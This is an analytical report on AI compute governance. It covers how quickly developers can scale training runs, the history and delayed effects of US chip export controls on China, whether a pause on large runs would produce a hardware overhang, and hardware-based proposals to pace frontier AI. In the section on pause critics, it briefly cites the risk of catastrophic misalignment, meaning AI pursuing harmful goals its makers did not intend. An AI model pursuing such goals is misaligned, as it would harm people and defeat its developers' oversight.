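The routes matter on different timescales. The table below assumes a developer whose largest run uses 10 per cent of its chips and whose stock grows fourfold a year. It compares a run on half the chips with one that follows the usual fivefold trend. Both runs last 90 days, and all multiples are relative to the developer's largest run today.

| When the run starts | Growth in chips | Run on half the chips | Run on the usual trend |
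|---|---|---|---|
| In one month | 1.1× | 5.6× | 1.1× |
| In six months | 2× | 10× | 2.2× |
| In two years | 16× | 80× | 25× |

Within a month, a lab can increase its training compute almost only by reassigning chips that are already running. This is easier than it was in 2025 because single sites are now larger. In early December 2026, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, enough for a 90-day run using about nine times Grok 4's training compute. But SpaceX has leased part of the site to Anthropic. If Anthropic refused to give up the leased chips early, SpaceX could not get any of them back before April 2027, because it can't give notice until January.

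A developer can build another cluster the size of Colossus 1 in six months if the chips are already on order. That could be decisive for a newcomer, as it was for xAI, but another 100,000 H100e would have added only about 6 per cent to OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. A leading developer could therefore achieve a tenfold increase in six months in theory, but it would have to move 40 per cent of its chips from other work to the training run.

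These estimates are probably optimistic, because the building and leasing cases were successes that became public. A developer has no reason to announce that a competitor refused it a data centre, or a builder that a project planned for four months took twelve. The cases show what is possible in good conditions, but not how often attempts succeed. Successful reallocations, by contrast, may go unreported, since a developer could put half its chips on one run without telling anyone.

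Over two years, a developer can order new chips and build gigawatt sites, but so can its rivals. The advantage over the usual trend falls from about fivefold to threefold, because the trend has depended on developers giving training a growing share of their chips. It would fall further if deliveries fell short. About $214 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as a supplier securing financing or permits, and nearly all of it is due after September 2027. If the developer's chip stock grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, its training run in two years would be 45 times today's size, less than twice the trend.

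## Export controls as a test of limiting hardware

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Its export controls are the closest thing to an experiment in limiting hardware, but the results are hard to interpret because the rules kept changing, some restricted chips reached China anyway, and nobody knows how China would have done without the controls. Still, they have been in place for four years, long enough to show that such limits take effect slowly.

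### Four years of rules

| Date | Change in the American rules | What it meant for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips that combine high speed with fast links, such as the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold them the H800, which has slower links |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the H800 | Nvidia sold them the H20, with about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed |
| December 2024 | Ban on HBM sold separately | Chinese chip makers lost their legal source of advanced memory |
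| April to August 2025 | Licence required for the H20, then licences promised in return for a share of revenue | H20 sales stopped for some months |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Sales of the H200 allowed case by case | They could apply for a chip as fast as the H100, with more memory |
| November 2026 | Licence required for large-scale remote use of chips abroad | Renting overseas became much harder |

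The government sometimes loosened the controls as well as tightening them, and the H200 decision could have undone much of their effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. But an American licence doesn't guarantee a sale, because China has its own import controls. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported that the developer Moonshot had got round both countries' rules.

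Until November 2026, the controls mostly restricted where chips could be exported rather than who could use them, so a Chinese company that couldn't import a Blackwell could legally rent one in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that American officials were mapping these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3, its latest large model.

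The rule of 19 November closes most of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the cluster that trained Grok 4. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several small sites.

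Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

### Why the effect comes late

A ban on chip sales does not immediately reduce computing power. The H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2023 still work, and developers can keep training with them for years.

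Buyers also stock up when they see a ban coming. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the memory ban took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for around 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators if none fail in packaging. Huawei had also obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through an intermediary. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026, about two years after the ban.

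The gap then opens only as rivals install chips that the restricted side can't buy. Suppose two fleets each start with 100,000 H100s, and each owner adds 100,000 chips every two years and retires none. One owner always buys the latest generation, which is 2.5 times as fast as the one before, while the other can buy only H100s. The last column assumes that the restricted owner also bought an extra 100,000 chips just before the ban.

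| Years after the ban | Refreshed fleet (H100e) | Restricted fleet (H100e) | Restricted fleet with stockpile (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 (100%) | 200,000 (200%) |
| 2 | 350,000 | 200,000 (57%) | 300,000 (86%) |
| 4 | 975,000 | 300,000 (31%) | 400,000 (41%) |
| 6 | 2,540,000 | 400,000 (16%) | 500,000 (20%) |

With the stockpile, the restricted owner starts ahead and is only slightly behind after two years. After six years it has a fifth of its rival's computing power, even though its own fleet kept growing. Judging the ban after two years would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

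The real delay was probably longer than the example suggests. Chinese buyers missed little of the H100 generation at first, because they could buy the H800. Blackwell was the first generation that Nvidia could not sell them in a near-equal version, and it reached other customers in volume only in early 2025. Developers need several months to train a model and more time to prepare it for release. A rule from October 2022 might therefore not have its full effect on models until 2026 or later.

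### How much hardware China has

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used Epoch AI's usual method to estimate that it had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. Together these amount to 81,000 H100e, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the American site Colossus 2. The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, and even the upper bound is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2 has grown since then, which lowers the central estimate to about 5.5 per cent.

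Electricity doesn't seem to limit Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 MW of power for computing, or 2.1 kW per H100e, compared with about 0.64 kW at Colossus 2. China can partly make up for inefficient chips with more power, and it has a lot of data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds there, against 56 GW in the United States. The gap in AI computing is much wider. In early 2025, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in their data and China had 15 per cent.

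Looking at only one site can be misleading, since China could spread its chips over many sites. A larger campus, possibly used by ByteDance, has an estimated 123,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects 388,000 there by the third quarter of 2027. That would narrow the gap between the two countries' largest sites, but the increase alone would take about 30 per cent of the computing power Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

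Total production is therefore the better measure. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, worth 23 million. That puts Huawei's output below 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Memory explains much of the difference:

| Source of memory | Huawei accelerators, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
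| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

These are estimates, and the smuggling figures are especially speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue. But more than a quarter of the year's chips seem to depend on a stock that Huawei can't legally replace.

China's own HBM production is growing fast. CXMT, the main producer, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect it to use 100,000 a month in 2028. But Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using Chinese HBM alone, would make only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Its advantage in total computing power, the product of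 the two, would fall from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

The second factor is the generation effect from the two-fleet example. Because of controls on lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei's first chip to come close to the B200's peak speed is due in late 2028, four years after the B200.

### How far the models lag

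The gap in models is far smaller than the gap in chips. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and said that the American advantage was in total compute. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues still placed China at the frontier. Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

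A Chinese developer can have much less hardware than the leading developers and still be only months behind. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple the effect of that compute each year, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. A Chinese developer with the same algorithms but a tenth of the training compute would match today's frontier in ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months. With a twenty-fifth of the compute, it would take 14 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks likely, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be only seven months behind.

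So a nine-month lag isn't evidence that the controls failed, but it doesn't prove that they worked either, because Chinese developers were already behind before October 2022. Chinese companies can also reduce the controls' effect by using a larger share of their chips for final training runs, as Z.ai and MiniMax seem to have done.

The most direct evidence of how losing hardware slows a developer comes from Moonshot, which rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. If each release needs a fixed amount of computing, that slowdown would mean losing about half of Moonshot's supply. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's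 Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, may slip to mid-2027.

This is only an expectation, since the rule was a week old when the report appeared. Moonshot may still find chips in China, and a company that hopes for looser rules has some reason to describe the harm as large.

### What else could explain China's pace

Renting chips abroad has probably been the largest way around the controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) (in Russian) cites an estimate that overseas cloud services give Chinese companies about 1 million H100e in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year. Before the November rule, the same forecast put this at 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had already begun to restrict such rentals with a quota that reserves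 51 per cent of partners' capacity for non-Chinese customers.

Some chips arrived illegally. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of using more of them in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Smuggling is unlikely to close the overall gap. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, and its output still reached only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

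Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from computing somebody else paid for. Kratsios also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, and The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

Chinese developers have also learned to use scarce compute more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* credits scarcity with encouraging compute-efficient models whose weights anyone can download. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai says performs like models three or four times as large. Rivals can copy efficiency more easily than other advantages, at least when a developer publishes its methods, and a rival with more chips then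 benefits too.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted rentals. Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot may help, since both face the same safeguards but Moonshot depends heavily on overseas sites. Z.ai has built a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware. If Moonshot falls further behind Z.ai in 2027, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the new rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

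### Whether controls speed up Chinese supply

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chip makers a protected market. A Huawei executive quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* claimed in 2025 that domestic chips had largely overcome the American curbs, and Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China in the same quarter. Developers who might have stayed with Nvidia now have to make Huawei's chips work. Epoch AI thinks this could start a cycle: developers find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more developers switch.

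So far, this cycle seems to have barely started for training. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, about half of those Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but only to serve users. Besides Z.ai, the exceptions include the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

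The controls have almost certainly increased demand for Chinese chips. They have also restricted the machines and memory needed to make those chips, which seems to matter more until about 2028, but the balance is less certain after that. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or up to about a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. By increasing demand for Chinese chips, the controls could therefore help create a supply that the United States can't cut off by refusing to sell its own.

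### From one country to everyone

Export controls hold back one group of developers while the others continue, so China's lag doesn't measure how much a limit on everyone, as some governance proposals envisage, would slow the frontier. In the two-fleet example, if neither owner could buy new chip generations, both would follow the restricted column. Neither would fall behind the other, but each fleet's computing power would grow fourfold in six years instead of 25-fold.

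Most of the leaks would also be smaller under a general limit. Chinese developers rent newer chips in places where they are legal, smuggle them out, and distil models trained on them. If nobody could install such chips, there would be no overseas data centres to rent them from and no models trained on them to distil. In this respect the Chinese case probably understates what a well-enforced general limit could do. Developers could still find efficiency gains, and all of them would have a reason to look.

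Stockpiling could be worse under a general limit than under the export controls on China. Chinese buyers competed for chips and memory with customers who had no reason to hurry, but under a general limit every developer would try to buy early. But memory makers have already sold most of their output for the next year, so the rush might raise prices more than deliveries. Developers would also start with much larger stocks than China had in 2022, and could move those chips to bigger training runs.

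The Chinese experience applies most directly to enforcement. Nvidia responded to the first two rules with new chips designed to comply, and the government took four years to restrict remote use. The memory ban took about two years to exhaust the stockpile. A government that wanted to slow training within months would have to restrict the use of chips already in operation as well as stop sales.

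## Whether a pause would be followed by a jump

A pause restricts the use of chips already in operation by stopping the largest training runs for a fixed time, whether governments or developers impose it. A common objection is that this only postpones progress, because factories keep making accelerators and engineers keep improving them while nobody trains a larger model. On this view, the pause creates a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that the first run afterward can use all at once.

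Critics of a pause think such a jump would be more dangerous than steady growth. Developers make models safer by testing them and correcting the faults they find, and *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that sudden progress leaves less time for this. The essay attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment (AI that pursues harmful goals its makers did not intend) to cases where progress is very fast.

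### The size of the first run

The world's compute stock grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a pause stops only the largest training runs, nobody retires any chips, and the first run after the pause uses the same share of the stock, for the same length of time, as the last run before it. The new run would then be larger by the same factor as the stock, which is about 1.8 (the square root of 3.3) after a six-month pause and 3.3 after a year.

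Chip purchases might fall during the pause. In a normal year, purchases add 2.3 to the stock, which grows from 1 to 3.3. If buyers halve their planned purchases, they add 1.15 and the stock ends at about 2.2. The last column of the table shows a more pessimistic case, in which purchases drop to half of today's rate and stay there.

| Length of pause | Purchases as planned | Half the planned purchases | Half of today's rate, no growth |
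|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 1 year | 3.3× | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| 2 years | 11× | 5.9× | 2.2× |
| 3 years | 36× | 18× | 2.8× |

For a short pause the three cases are close together. Over several years, the jump depends mostly on whether purchases keep growing.

None of these runs is larger than the developer could have reached without a pause, but after a pause the developer would get there in one step. After a six-month pause, that step would hardly be unusual, since developers often go that long between large runs. After a year-long pause, it would still be much smaller than the 17-fold difference in training compute between GPT-4 and Grok 3, which came out almost two years apart. A developer in a hurry could also give the run a larger share of its chips, but it could do that without a pause.

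Better algorithms would add to the jump if research continued. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so the first training run after a one-year pause would be equivalent to one with about 12 times the compute of the last run before it. By their estimate of how time horizons respond to such an increase, the new model could complete tasks about three times as long, which is roughly a year's progress at the pre-2024 pace in a single model.

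A reader replying to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, estimated a far larger increase. The reader imagined a three-year pause with three new chip generations, each four times as good as the last, for a 64-fold gain. Equal progress in algorithms gives another factor of 64, and spending that doubles every year gives a factor of 8, for a total of about 32,000. But Nvidia releases a new architecture only every two years, and performance per dollar has grown about 1.35-fold a year, or 2.5-fold in three years. Using that rate and the estimate of 3.5-fold a year for algorithms, the total is about 840. That would still be an enormous increase, but the reader's figure is nearly 40 times too high.

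### Catching up or resuming

All of this assumes that a developer can make good use of the extra chips immediately. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simplified models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, labs catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a one-year pause leaves them permanently a year behind. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two but does not know where.

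For a leading lab that pauses alone, it matters a great deal whether it can catch up afterward or only resume. Suppose it is six months ahead of its closest rival and stops for nine months. When the pause ends, the rival is three months ahead. The lab's next large run restores its six-month lead if it can catch up, but it stays three months behind if it can only resume.

Two common objections to pausing, that a jump would follow and that the lab would permanently lose its lead, therefore cannot both be fully true. A full jump requires the lab to catch up, which would make the loss of its lead temporary. A partial jump and a partial loss of the lead are compatible.

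A lab that pauses alone can catch up only if it keeps taking delivery of chips, because it would lose its place in the queue if it stopped ordering. It could use the chips freed from training to serve customers, but some customers would leave when rivals released better models.

Full catch-up is unlikely for other reasons too. AI Impacts points out that labs learn from each large run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a lab that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also speed up later progress by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and helping with the research. METR found that AI help probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so the help with research matters more than it seemed to in 2023. A lab that spent a year with its old models would have weaker AI help, and its algorithms would improve less than they otherwise would have.

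If the leader pauses, its followers may slow down as well. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models and using American algorithms. A pause by a single lab should likewise slow its rivals to the extent that they copy it.

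*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, takes an intermediate view, in which a six-month pause delays progress and the curve then partly "snaps back". In felipecalerof's account, safety work may be most useful in a critical window just before models become dangerous, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. If developers pause too early and the rapid growth afterwards coincides with that window, researchers will have less time in it than if there had been no pause.

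*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause loses useful time only if developers then use up the overhang faster than they would have passed through the last stage without a pause. If that stage would have taken a couple of years, they would have to use up the overhang within months, which the essay describes as improbable. The essay may underestimate how fast developers can use the hardware, because one training run of three to five months can use every chip that has accumulated. The experiments and smaller runs that a careful developer would want to do first take longer.

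### Pauses in other technologies

If overhangs usually produce jumps, history should contain examples. In a 2023 study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies and the other with 21 case studies of sudden progress. He looked for cases in which progress followed a clear trend, paused because of an outside cause, and then rapidly returned to the trend because an important input had improved during the pause.

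He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. The record then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed.

The other candidates fit less well. Optical cables and particle accelerators both went through slow periods followed by fast ones, but the causes were technical difficulties and new designs rather than outside restrictions. American prohibition of alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, was an actual ban, but Heninger could not find data on production costs, and people drank less after it than before. A reader suggested the treaty that limited warships between the world wars, since the US Navy grew greatly after it lapsed. Heninger found that the tonnage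 data were off by a factor of ten in places. The size of a navy also depends mostly on whether a country expects a war.

A commenter on the study objected that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anybody trains a frontier model. The land speed record, the one case with something like a jump, supports this objection, because aircraft makers kept improving engines while the record went unbroken.

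The lack of jumps among the hundreds of graphs searched is fairly weak evidence about AI. It mostly reflects a lack of suitable pauses, since very few technologies have had a pause imposed from outside while a key input kept improving.

Heninger's explanations may be more useful than his count. He argued that governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the suspension a year later. A limit on training that rises in small steps would release the overhang gradually. AI Impacts lists ways a limit could instead end abruptly: it could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it out of fear of a foreign rival.

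Heninger also doubted that GPUs would keep improving during a pause in AI development. A pause in racing did not affect jet engine makers because record-breaking cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines. AI developers are among the largest buyers of GPUs, so a pause in their work could affect GPU makers.

### Whether chip purchases would continue

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce demand for the hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure that labs need. Chip makers would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Each of these effects could hold back progress after the pause.

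Readers replied that customers would still want to use existing models during a pause. Final training runs account for less than a tenth of OpenAI's compute spending, so pausing only the largest runs would free few chips. A pause would have to stop nearly all research and development to halve chip purchases directly.

The 2026 shortage gives evidence on whether customers would take up chips freed by a pause. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that every type of GPU was sold out for on-demand rental, which requires no long contract. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reports that several frontier labs feared they had bought too little compute. According to Hsiao's *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier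 race* (2026), labs still had to find infrastructure for rapidly growing demand in September, when some AI leaders were calling for a slowdown.

If a pause had begun that spring, developers could have rented out every chip it freed, so they would have had little reason to cancel orders. After the pause, a developer would have had to take the accumulated chips back from paying customers, some with contracts, before it could start a much larger run. This would have made a jump slower and more expensive, but still possible.

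The 2023 essay, by contrast, argued from the shortage at that time that chip makers, already cautious about expanding during a boom, would be even more cautious when their largest customers cut back. A reader replied that there may simply be physical limits to how fast anyone can build. The 2026 evidence fits the reader's explanation somewhat better, since SK Hynix was investing more in capacity and still expected a long memory shortage.

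*Compute Shortage, Overbooked Components*, a July post by the pseudonymous blogger kakashiii111, disputed that chips themselves were scarce and claimed that many GPUs were sitting unused while their data centres were unfinished. The blog is a weak source, but the gap between chips sold and chips running at the end of 2025 is consistent with the claim.

By late November the chip rental market had begun to ease. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 per cent, and that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI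 start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers.

The easing was uneven. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk as saying that groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some of the tightly connected clusters that large training runs need were getting more expensive. Musk was describing his own company's products, so his statement is only modest evidence. In Parekh's figures, B200 rents were still 48 per cent higher than in late August.

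Lower expectations could reduce purchases more than the freed chips would, because buyers order for the customers they hope to have in two or three years. A crash in November wiped about $3 trillion off the stock market. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, and others said that investors feared regulation of AI. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, instead blame weak revenue. They note that AI shares were already falling before the election, and cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Whichever explanation is right, investment depends on expected income, and a pause would probably lower those expectations.

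Chip deliveries would respond to a pause much later than share prices would. Memory makers have already sold much of their output for 2027, so a pause that began now would probably have little effect on deliveries in its first year and a growing effect after that. If purchases went as planned for a year and then fell to half the planned level, the compute stock at the end of a two-year pause would be about seven times its size at the start, instead of eleven times.

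### Stopping chips or buildings as well

Some proposals would extend a pause to hardware, partly because an overhang makes a fixed limit harder to enforce. At the rates used above for chips and algorithms, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 4.7-fold a year. After three years, a model that once cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million, so many more companies and governments could afford to break the limit. The most advanced developers would also have more to gain from breaking it. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute would become "dry tinder" under a long international agreement and could lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

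If chip production stopped on the day the pause began, the stock of running chips would still grow for some months as owners installed chips they had already bought. Installing all the chips that were waiting at the end of 2025 would have increased the running stock by 25 to 67 per cent. After that the stock would stay flat, so a three-year pause would leave hardly more compute than a one-year pause. When production restarted, the stock would grow from this level, not from the level it would have reached without the pause. Hardware would therefore follow the resume model even if algorithms partly caught up.

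Restarting would take time because chip makers would need to bring back workers and suppliers, and any factory upgrade they had put off would still take about two years. Engineers might have kept designing chips during the pause, but a better design adds little until factories have made it in large numbers. A reader of the 2023 essay preferred to delay chip factories, arguing that five lost years of construction would take longer to make up than lost work on software.

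A ban that covered only new data centres would leave a larger overhang, because factories would keep making chips. Owners could store them or use them to replace older chips at existing sites. If a site's power supply stayed fixed, replacing chips could raise its computing power by at most about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which work per watt improves. Over three years that would compound to 2.7-fold, compared with 36-fold if building were unrestricted. Stored chips could not produce an immediate jump when the ban ended, because a new gigawatt site usually takes two years or more to build.

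Both measures would be far more disruptive than a pause on large runs, because they would restrict the supply of existing AI services and slow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Part of the jump would also remain, because researchers could keep improving algorithms on the chips they already had. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the first large run after a one-year halt in both chip production and large runs would still be equivalent to one using at least 3.5 times as much compute as the last run before the halt. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since research also depends on a growing supply of chips for experiments.

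## Proposals to regulate pace through hardware

A government that wants to slow AI development can regulate hardware at any stage, from the machines that make chips to the chips already running. The stage it chooses largely determines how soon a limit takes effect and whether outsiders could detect violations.

### Six points of intervention

ASML, at the start of the chip supply chain, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines. The Dutch government could ban their export, and the United States has some influence over that decision. Because the machines take a long time to deliver and install, a ban would reduce chip output only after about two years, and factories that already had them would keep producing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and judged that nobody could cheat by building a secret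 factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex.

TSMC and the three HBM makers control the next step. If they stopped deliveries, chips already in production would keep arriving for some months, and owners would need a few more months to get the last ones running. The world's compute stock would probably stop growing within a year, unless buyers had stockpiled parts as Chinese companies did.

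A limit on chip sales would work a little faster, but it would have to cover more than sales to include the TPUs Google has made for its own data centres. The government would also have to decide who gets the chips. If it divided them according to past purchases, it would protect the companies that are already ahead. Chips are much easier to hide than factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace about 78 per cent of the world's AI chips to an owner, and they estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

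Local and state authorities issue most permits for data centres, while utilities and their regulators control grid connections. Refusing new projects a permit or a grid connection would have little effect for two years or more, because construction already under way would continue. Developers could also refit old sites, generate their own power or build in another country.

The last point of control is the use of chips already running. Developers and cloud companies control this use directly, and a law could change it within days. But a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers.

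The timings in this table are rough estimates from the lead times and delivery lags of 2025 and 2026.

| Point of intervention | Who controls it | When new supply would fall | Visibility of a breach | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML, Dutch and American governments | 2 years or more | High | Older tools |
| Wafers and HBM | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and their governments | 6–12 months | High | Stockpiles, slower memory, Chinese suppliers |
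| Chip sales | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, US Commerce Department | 3–6 months | Medium | Renting abroad, smuggling |
| Data-centre permits | Local and state authorities | 2 years or more, or at once if work under way must stop | High | Refits, converted buildings, other countries |
| Power connections | Utilities and regulators | 2–5 years | Fairly high | On-site generation, more efficient chips |
| Use of installed chips | Developers and cloud companies | No effect on supply, but runs could shrink within days | Low without inspectors or meters | Undeclared chips, better algorithms |

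Limits on chip supply stop a developer's stock from growing but do not shrink its training runs. A developer that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest run could raise that share to half, which would keep the run growing at the usual fivefold a year for one year after the last delivery. The first five limits could therefore take up to a year longer to affect the largest runs than the table shows. Only a limit on chip use could shrink those runs within months.

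### Proposals to pace AI research

Most of the prominent American proposals of 2026 concern use. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to Willison (2026), who gives the number of signatures as 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026) reported that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary. The letter did not specify which chips, buildings or training runs a slowdown should restrict.

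In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that they then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He said pacing did not mean halting training. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

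On 30 November Amodei outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

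The waiting period would not limit how many chips a developer has, and the developer could still serve the new model to customers, run experiments and use older models for research while it waited. The hardware part of Amodei's plan is aimed at China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to keep export controls and supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills.

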